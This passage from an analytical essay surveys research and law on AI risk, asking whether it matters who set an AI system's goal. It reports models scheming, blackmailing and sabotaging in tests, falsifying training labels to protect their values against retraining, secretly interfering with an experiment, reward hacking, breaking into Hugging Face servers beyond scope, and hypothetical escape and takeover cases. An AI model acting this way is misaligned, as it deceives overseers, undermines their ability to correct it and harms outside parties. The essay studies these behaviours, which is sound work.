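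The same experiment gives a small test of optimization strength. With a long-term goal, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters schemed in 81% of runs, and one with 32 billion schemed in 79%. The larger model is presumably more capable, but both rates may be too close to the maximum to show any effect of size.

Detailed hints acted somewhat like extra ability, because they supplied a plan the model would otherwise have had to find. Replacing a light hint with a detailed one raised OpenAI's o1 from 71% to 98%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 63% to 69%. Difficulty finding a plan apparently held o1 back more than it did Claude.

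Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 agents in scenarios with no malicious instructions and found that misconduct was common. They call the misconduct intrinsic because they attribute it to the agents' own decisions. In one example, an agent summarizing patient records for an overwhelmed hospital proposes sending the records to an outside service to save time. The choice is the agent's own, but it serves the assigned job of producing summaries quickly. This is still an assigned goal pursued badly, under the rule that a subgoal inherits the origin of the goal it serves.

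### Keeping the goal and changing the training

Anthropic later used its blackmail scenario and two similar ones to test the effect of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training, then put them through the same tests, which tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
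|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with more discussion of ethics and values | About 3% |
| Examples of advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The most efficient training used advice examples, which gave the same improvement as the largest set of temptation examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It did so even though a person faced the dilemma in these examples and the model only talked it through, whereas in the tests the model itself had to act.

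The goals in the tests came from the prompts and stayed the same, and training on a modest amount of ethical advice probably didn't make the model much weaker, yet misconduct fell by a factor of about 20. This is good evidence against the claim that strength is enough to make a model dangerous, at least for models of this ability. But it doesn't refute the more careful redundancy reading, because the training may have changed the goal the model was actually pursuing, from "serve American interests" to something like "serve American interests by honest means".

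Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mainly from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If this account is right, the model's willingness to use blackmail came from its training, even though people had assigned the goal it was pursuing.

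Low scores on these tests can be misleading. After being trained on scenarios similar to the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Anthropic has used the newer methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but later Claude models still broke into real systems during the 2026 cybersecurity tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded that.

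### When an instruction conflicts with a trained-in goal

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an assigned task conflicts with something the model learned to value. Models read 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help run a system for monitoring citizens. The researchers asked them to label each record only by whether the Claude model had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

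The researchers then changed how the prompt said the label would be used. In the standard version, developers would train future models to avoid the behaviour in records labelled non-compliant, so an accurate label would discourage ethical refusals. In the reversed version, developers would train them to avoid the behaviour in records labelled compliant, so an accurate label would protect those refusals.

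Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time in the standard version and 17% in the reversed version. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the accurate label was "non-compliant", then chose the other label because of what the training would do.

The result is well controlled because only the consequence changed, while the model, the records and the labelling task stayed the same. The models were assigned the goal of labelling accurately, but a trained-in preference often overrode it. Someone who read only the instructions would have been wrong about what the system was pursuing. An assigned goal is therefore easier to inspect than a trained-in one only if the system adopts it.

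Many people would share the preference for AI systems that refuse to help with mass surveillance. Falsifying labels is still dangerous, because developers use labels like these to train and monitor other models, and false ones make a model's successors harder to correct. When the researchers let the models decline to give a label, a more honest option, most Claude models usually declined, but several still gave the wrong label in 4–27% of cases.

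Capability doesn't explain the pattern well. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen records about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so models from other companies might falsify labels over different issues. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" in the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 86% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a valid label at all.

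In 11 of 20 runs of another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a fictional experiment it had objected to. Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. All the models had the same instructions, so differences in training probably explain more of the variation than differences in strength. But the researchers had adjusted the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the model most likely to remark that it might be in a test.

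### Subgoals at different stages of training

The argument about drives predicts that systems trained hard to achieve results will tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) checked this in one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts and counted the answers in which the model reasoned in favour of steps such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding its behaviour.

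| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The rate ended at less than half its starting level, but it should have kept rising as the model improved if optimization strength produced these subgoals regardless of the training. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 36% before reinforcement learning to 22% after.

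The rise is less certain than the fall. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, little better than a coin toss, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions of the model reasoned for longer, some of the fall may come from this cutoff. The test also measures only what the model writes, because the model had no computer to break into and nowhere to copy itself.

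Even so, the result is evidence that stronger optimization does not automatically produce drives. It fits Tarsney's conclusion that predicting an agent's choices can require knowing what process produced its goals. A defender of the strength view could reply that a model has nothing to gain from resources or survival when solving a short math problem, but would have something to gain on longer tasks. That seems reasonable, but it makes the danger depend on the scope of the goal as well as the strength of optimization.

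### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can also create bad tendencies on purpose. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues summarize, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is useful for studying where goals come from because nobody tells the model to behave badly in general, and practice at writing insecure code shouldn't make it much more capable.

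*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar results for three versions of one model, trained on narrow medical, financial or sports material. They gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. A model's training history can therefore predict misconduct when its abilities are roughly the same or slightly worse. Like the prompt experiments, this is evidence against the simplest redundancy reading, but not against the one that assumes the goal is known.

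The effect is less general than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training early prevented it while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the narrow task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. This suggests the training may partly teach superficial habits rather than a stable goal.

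Larger models were also more susceptible in the study of 12 models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of the effect. If strong models pick up harmful tendencies more easily, the confounding problem returns, because a survey of models in use would find strength and bad trained-in goals together, and it would be hard to tell which caused the harm. The result also somewhat supports the necessity reading, at least for this route to misconduct, since small models may not generalize enough to turn bad advice about one subject into bad behaviour everywhere. However, the two most recently released models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* were the least susceptible, so developers may be learning to prevent the effect as models improve.

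Prevention may also hide some of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes research in which three countermeasures reduced misaligned answers, but some reappeared after particular prompts, some of which were harmless.

Companies don't normally train models on harmful advice, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, compared a version of o3-mini trained to reward hack with an ordinary one on three tests of deception, and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's imitation of the Hugging Face attack gives stronger evidence, since only the copy of Opus 4.8 trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking carried out the attack. These experiments are closer to real development than the ones with harmful advice, because the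 bad tendency comes from an attempt to teach something useful.

### Preferences that nobody specified

Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that ordinary training had produced without anyone intending them. They described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is:

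P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes are 1 apart in value and each has a spread of 1, the model picks the better one about 76% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it does so about 98% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples sampled were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Some of the preferences were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as Omohundro's account predicts. But they were more averse to gaining power by coercion, the opposite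 of what the paperclip story suggests.

It is less clear that these preferences are goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the finding with seven newer models, whose choices they could predict with 94% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

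The models could do better work when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well, and judges preferred the result 77% of the time. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. The preferences Mazeika and colleagues measured therefore seem to predict answers to questions about preferences better than they predict effort. If a goal has to predict what a system does, many of these preferences barely count as goals.

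*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also disputes that each model has a single ranking. Suppose a model picks *x* over *y* 80% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time. If it had one ranking and its errors were purely random, it should pick *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. If it picks *x* only 60% of the time, its preferences aren't circular, but a single ranking with random errors can't explain them. Violations of this kind appeared in every model and dataset examined. A model may have several rankings and switch between them depending on the circumstances, which would make its behaviour harder to predict from any list of its preferences.

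The labelling experiment shows that some trained-in preferences do affect behaviour. The model in that experiment could protect something it valued by choosing a word, while Zhou and Ackerman's models had to write a better essay and trust a fictional sponsor. The labelling experiment also tested refusals on ethical grounds, which developers train deliberately, rather than a side effect of training such as valuing one nationality over another. Trained-in goals may therefore differ greatly in how much they affect behaviour, even within one model.

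### Agents with no task

If capable systems readily form dangerous goals of their own, those goals might appear when nobody gives them anything to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each with no assigned task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent could save notes for itself or message a human operator.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started from how ants find food, designed a search algorithm based on it, wrote a program to test it and looked for its own mistakes. In another four runs the agent experimented on its own behaviour, and in the remaining seven it wrote philosophically about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. No agent asked for more abilities or tried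 to keep running after its session ended.

The ant algorithm is about the closest these experiments come to a self-generated goal, and it was harmless. But the instructions told agents that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so the general aim of exploring was arguably assigned. The difference between models suggests that training influenced what they chose. The agents also had no internet access and couldn't run programs, which left them few ways to do harm.

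In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents more to work with by building files for four imaginary public services, including a hospital planning its staffing and a city dividing up its budget. They left problems in the files that an agent could find and fix. Ten models completed 2,400 runs. The agents received a simple task in a quarter of the runs and open instructions, such as "Do what you want," in the rest.

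Agents with open instructions read the records in 97% of runs, but in 80% they wrote nothing and kept going until they ran out of time or turns. Only 19% of the open runs produced a file or a self-assigned task, compared with 86% of runs with an assigned task. In about a third of the open runs, the agent said it needed instructions. Agents tested the limits of the environment in 0.7% of all steps, mostly by reasoning about blocked software. They did this less often than in an earlier experiment where the same models had no records to read.

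This is weak evidence against the idea that today's models have hidden ambitions they would act on if given the opportunity. It is much weaker evidence about stronger systems, since the ten models included several small or older ones and nothing in the files offered real power. The experiment also can't test the redundancy reading, which would require comparing a self-generated goal with an identical assigned one.

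The low rate of misconduct may also reflect inactivity more than good values. Kozachek and Srivastava ran another 600 trials in which they told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Most models again did little, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs. In 35% of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, which no other model did in these trials. Nothing suggests that it meant to mislead anyone, but a hospital or city relying on those files could still have made a bad decision.

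## Classifying AI risk by who or what set the goal

Researchers, companies and lawmakers have had to decide how much a goal's origin should count in order to categorize AI risks and write definitions for AI laws. Many lists sort risks by who or what caused the harm and whether it was intentional, which is closely related to the goal's origin. Legal definitions, by contrast, no longer require that a person set the system's goals.

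### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous by cause and timing. The cause can be a deliberate human act, a mistake, something in the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. Each can take effect before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
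|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An insider sabotages the software | A hacker reverses the goal of a system built to cure cancer, so that it causes cancer |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | A user issues a badly thought-out command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept the system friendly |
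| Independently | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals | A system behaves well for years, then turns on people |

In Yampolskiy's classification, the cause is whatever made the system dangerous, which can differ from whoever set its goal. The owners of Bostrom's paperclip factory set the goal deliberately, but the danger would count as a mistake. Yampolskiy lists self-preservation and resource acquisition, the drives Omohundro described, mainly under mistakes. This fits the rule that a subgoal has the same origin as the goal it serves.

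Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind, because its designer could include every other kind of flaw on purpose. This argument concerns the worst a designer could do and is weak evidence of what usually happens. ChaosGPT, for example, had about as hostile a purpose as anyone could give it, but did little more than post two tweets. Yampolskiy also writes that risk grows with a system's intelligence, and that even a well-designed, benign system may be dangerous because it is much faster and more intelligent than people. So although his taxonomy sorts risks by cause, his explanation of how large the danger can get depends partly on the system's ability.

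### The MIT repository's causal categories

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) adapted Yampolskiy's scheme for a database at MIT. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. The researchers label each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of the three labels also has an "other" category for risks that are mixed or unclear.

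They could label 1,480 of the risks. The sources attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and the remaining 21% were classified as "other" (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional harms each made up 35%. Most risks (62%) arose after deployment, and only 13% before it.

These shares measure how often people have written about each kind of risk, not how often it occurs. If ten frameworks include the same risk, it can appear in the database ten times. Slattery and colleagues point out that the database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, and that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would label new risks consistently.

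Two careful researchers could label the same event in opposite ways. The repository defines a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the people and the system involved may expect different things. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents planned to get into Hugging Face's servers, while OpenAI expected them to stay inside the test. The break-ins look intentional from the agents' side and unintentional from the company's. Researchers could also disagree about which entity caused the harm, because people at OpenAI had reduced the safeguards.

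### Google DeepMind's division by intent

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups severe risks by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately tells a system to do harm that its developer doesn't want. In misalignment, the system knowingly does such harm. In a mistake, the system doesn't know its actions will be harmful, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, where changing one party's behaviour would not have prevented the harm.

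DeepMind chose these groups because they call for different defences. Developers can counter malicious users by controlling who can access dangerous capabilities. They can counter a misaligned system by improving its training and by treating it as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and close monitoring. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, should prevent most severe mistakes.

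In DeepMind's sense, an AI is misaligned if it knowingly does something its makers would object to, wherever its goal came from. The paperclip goal came from the owners in Bostrom's factory story and from training in Yudkowsky's version, but both machines are misaligned if they know that their makers would object to losing the planet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would also count, even though people had assigned their task, because many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope.

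DeepMind defines both misuse and misalignment as harm the developer didn't want, so a developer who builds a malicious system on purpose, the case Yampolskiy fears most, seems to fall outside both. DeepMind acknowledges that its groups overlap and don't cover everything. Its approach to misuse also starts with capability. It first tests whether a model could help cause severe harm and adds safeguards only if it could.

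### How "human-defined" left the legal definitions

In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles that defined an AI system as one working toward "human-defined objectives". In 2023 its member countries replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit".

The OECD explained that an AI system's objectives are explicit when a developer programs them directly. They can be implicit in rules that people specify, or when a system can learn new objectives. Its examples include a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules, which has the implicit objective of protecting lives, and ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback.

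These examples depart from human design to different degrees. People wrote the traffic rules to protect lives, so people still chose the car's unstated objective. ChatGPT's objectives are trained-in goals, some of which nobody may have chosen.

The European Union made the same change. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "human-defined objectives", and a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021), which represents national governments, kept the phrase. The European Parliament replaced it with "explicit or implicit objectives" in its June 2023 amendments. The final Act, in force since August 2024, uses the Parliament's phrase. According to the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), implicit objectives may arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment, and people may have to deduce them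 from the system's behaviour.

Under the old wording, a company could have argued that a system with trained-in goals had no human-defined objectives and so was not legally an AI system. If that argument had succeeded, the law would have covered a spam filter with a stated objective but perhaps not a language model whose goals nobody had chosen. A court might well have rejected the argument, since people design the training, but the new wording avoids the question.

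The Act still accounts for human intentions by separating a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant is to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. Even when the objective comes from training, the provider has to specify the intended purpose.

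### Responsibility and remedy

The best reason to still ask who or what set an AI's goal is that it helps people decide who should answer for a harm and what to change. Suppose an AI agent that manages a pharmacy's stock orders a hundred times the usual amount of an opioid. If an employee told it to, planning to sell the drug, the pharmacy should cut off the employee's access and call the police. If the agent was following the owner's instruction to "never run out of anything", the owner should rewrite the instruction. If training taught the agent that large orders earn approval, the developer has to retrain it and warn every other pharmacy that uses the same model.

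The order and the agent's abilities are the same in each case, so the pharmacy could not decide what to do from a classification based on strength alone. This argument holds even if the redundancy reading is true, because that reading is about forecasting harm, not investigating harm that has already happened.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, matches causes with remedies in this way. Chin recommends measures such as checking customers' identities, detecting malicious use and strengthening cybersecurity for intentional harm, and better accountability and analysis of what caused the failure for unintentional harm. The matches are only approximate, since stronger cybersecurity would also have helped against OpenAI's agents, which nobody had told to attack Hugging Face.

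Naming the AI system as the cause can also obscure who is responsible. *Astra* (2026), a newer scheme that also sorts risks by timing, responsible entity and intent, names the AI system as the responsible party when a failure comes from its design. But people chose that design, and a machine can't pay compensation. Yampolskiy warned that criminals might create software to commit crimes while shielding themselves from legal responsibility, and classifying the software as the responsible party could make that easier. Khlaaf objects to talk of rogue AI for a similar reason. A scheme meant to establish accountability should trace a goal learned in training to the people who ran the training.

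Identifying a human culprit does not always clear the provider either. The EU's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers uses that the provider did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Parliament's amendment specified that those systems include other AI systems, so the definition fits cases where one agent passes a goal to another.

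Fixing one source of harm can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. At first it does harm by misunderstanding 100 honest requests and carrying out 20 malicious ones. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions better, which cuts the harmful misunderstandings to 10 but raises the number of malicious requests it carries out to 90. The number of harmful acts falls from 120 to 100. But if each malicious request it carries out does ten times as much damage as a misunderstanding, total damage roughly triples, even though a developer who tracked only misalignment would count the training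 as a success.

### When the origin is hidden, changing or mixed

In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) argue that a classification of AI systems should suit its purpose, be simple and clear, and stay stable over time. Who or what set a system's goal is often unclear and liable to change.

Anyone with access to an instruction can read it, but people have to infer a trained-in goal from the system's behaviour. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its 2026 incidents, but that finding is only as reliable as the tests behind it. DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes is also hard to apply because it depends on what the system knew. Mythos 5 rarely acknowledged during its incident that its target was real, although copies of the model could usually recognise that it was from the same evidence. DeepMind counts even an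 instinctive bias as a kind of knowledge, so it would probably call this behaviour misalignment, but under a narrower definition of knowledge it could be a mistake.

A goal's origin can also change while a system is running. Some of OpenAI's agents started on an assigned exercise but later ruined their own runs to help other agents. Classifying risks by when they arise is just as hard. Yampolskiy concedes that a system can acquire dangerous properties both before and after deployment, and that the line between the two stages is very blurry for a system that keeps improving itself. Slattery and colleagues add that companies now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuing cycles, so a fault may enter after one release and before the next.

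Even with complete information, some cases would be hard to label. An online forum post about autonomy imagines four of them, all set in 2028:

| What people ask for | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade using only the money a financial firm has allocated | Trades ahead of the firm's customers and uses inside information | Moderate profits from crimes that nobody notices |
| Plan how to blackmail a government, and present the plan before acting | Abducts a stranger to test the plan | The group erases the records without learning of the victim, who is locked in a room |
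| Build an autonomous version of itself, as a safety test | Escapes, and concludes that an autonomous AI must be malevolent | The system hides and gathers resources |
| Become self-aware and choose its own goals | Chooses to earn money and make itself more reliable | The system controls almost all the world's capital |

Classifying the four cases by who set the original goal would put them all together, because a person gave the first instruction in each. A badly supervised trading program would then be in the same category as a machine that has taken over the world economy. Classifying the cases by who chose the harmful act is also inconclusive. The would-be blackmailers wanted to do harm, but not to this victim, and they didn't know that the system was running a trial before it presented its plan. In the last case, the machine pursues its own goals, but it does so because someone told it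 to.

The stories aren't evidence of what makes AI dangerous, because their author invented the results. But each step in them is a recognisable kind of carelessness or misuse, and it is hard to say at which step the goal stops being the user's.

For mixed cases, DeepMind proposes using the defences from every group that applies. This works well for a developer, who can restrict malicious users and monitor the system at the same time. It is less helpful to a court, which may have to divide the blame between the blackmailers and the company that built the system.

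### Explaining harm and predicting its size

How useful it is to classify AI risk by the goal's origin depends on whether harm has already occurred. After a harm, investigators can look for the origin in instructions, training records and messages between agents, which can help them decide whom to hold responsible and what to fix. Before release, a regulator mainly needs to know how much harm the system might do.

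The European Parliament's amendments define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. Intent mostly affects the probability. Suppose a hostile user creates a 90% chance that a weak chatbot will attempt something harmful, but the chatbot can do at most $100 of damage. The expected loss is at most $90. A powerful agent with a harmless task and a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage has an expected loss of $1 million, yet a ranking by intent would put the chatbot first. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, part of a textbook by a French AI safety centre, avoids this problem by treating cause and severity separately. It notes that misuse, misalignment and failures of wider systems could each cause a global catastrophe.

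Origin still matters a great deal when comparing runs of the same system. If the hostile user gave the powerful agent a harmful task, and it too had a 90% chance of carrying it out, the expected loss would rise from $1 million to $900 million. But a regulator classifying the agent before release can't know which instructions it will receive. If the agent has a million users and one in 100,000 is malicious, about ten malicious people will probably give it instructions. Because assigned goals vary from one use to the next, the regulator can't use them to distinguish one product from another.

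A trained-in goal is part of the system itself, and every copy may share it, so knowing a goal's origin helps somewhat in predicting the size of a harm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on any given day. If the cause is careless instructions from unconnected users, an average of one copy will fail each day, and more than six will almost never fail on the same day. If the cause is a trained-in reaction to some event that all the copies see at once, no copies will fail on most days, but all 10,000 will fail together about once in 27 years. The average is one failure a day either way, so a regulator who looked only at average failure rates would miss the difference.

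## Classifying AI risk by capability, autonomy and reach

Regulators can't know in advance what instructions an AI system will receive, but they can find out how much computing power its developer used, which tools it can operate and how many people use it. The European Union's, California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models rely largely on facts like these, and none of them makes a developer's duties depend on who or what set the model's goal.

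### The EU's test for systemic risk

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), EU law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system's risk depends mainly on its use, such as policing or hiring. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but the rules for models already apply.

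The strictest of these cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, puts a model in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

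A common estimate of the computation that training requires is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of text brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer then has to notify the Commission.

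Annex XIII of the Act lists what the European Commission should consider when it designates a model. The list includes the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says the last two can be decisive. The list also covers the model's reach, including its number of end users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

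The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, so reach alone doesn't determine how a model is classified. If 10,000 companies used a model only to correct spelling, the Commission would still have to find that its capabilities or impact were comparable to those of the most advanced models.

### Capabilities, propensities and conditions of use

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts, including Bengio, drafted for the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

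The code requires companies to examine three sources of these risks. Capabilities include skill at hacking and at evading human oversight. Propensities, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, include misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness", a disregard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. The conditions of use include the model's tools, the amount of human oversight, the number of users and contact with other AI systems.

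Assessing a model's propensities takes its trained-in goals into account without requiring proof of where they came from. If a model tends to seek power, the company has to address that tendency whether it came from human writing, a badly chosen reward or an unknown source. The company can recognise the risk without knowing the cause, though it may need to know the cause to remove the tendency.

### California and New York

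California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and send summaries of any assessments of that risk from internal use of their models to the state.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

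- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Human oversight is separate from the origin of the goal. If someone orders an agent to empty bank accounts and then stops monitoring it, the thefts could still count because nobody oversees them, even though a person set the goal.

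New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York act's start date is January 1, 2027.

Both laws specify amounts of harm far larger than any AI agent is known to have caused. The Hugging Face break-ins killed nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion. They matter under such definitions mainly as evidence of what similar agents could do with better access or a more dangerous target.

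### What stands in for optimization strength

Under these laws, regulators use proxies for the ingredients of optimization strength: training computation and test results for capability, tools for access, and user numbers for reach. None of the laws measures strength itself. A strength score depends on the particular goal, and a general-purpose model can be given millions of different goals.

Training computation is the easiest of these to measure, but it doesn't capture how strongly a model optimizes after training. Suppose two agents use the same model, but one picks the best of 16 plans and the other picks the best of a million. The second optimizes much more strongly, yet both fall on the same side of the threshold because their training computation is identical. This gap matters in practice, because the runs with the most reasoning effort drove OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

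### Autonomy as a design choice

The Knight Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's abilities. It describes five levels of autonomy based on the user's role, using the example of an agent that helps write a research report.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works on the report |
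|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes articles while the user plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, but regularly asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
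| 5 | Observer | Does everything itself while the user can only watch and switch it off |

The essay proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute, should issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or setting. Certificates would help regulators notice what tests of ability can miss. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another needs a user to click "approve" once. A company that tests only for unaided success would consider the second agent much safer, even though the risks are nearly equal if the user approves everything.

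Measuring the levels is harder. In the essay's proposed test, an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. Otherwise testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. ChaosGPT would receive a low rating because it was incompetent, even though it largely ran by itself. The test measures how much independence an agent can use well, but a careless user can give an agent more than that.

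The definition of a user causes another problem because it includes other AI systems. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents paused until another agent told it to go ahead. In the essay's terms, the first agent had an approver, although no person had approved anything. A certificate meant to guarantee human control would have to specify that the approver is human.

### Four dimensions of an agent

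Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and apply the scheme to four systems. Autonomy ranges from acting only as a person dictates to needing no oversight for any task. Goal complexity rises from a single goal that an agent pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order. Generality ranges from mastery of one task to mastery of all human mental work.

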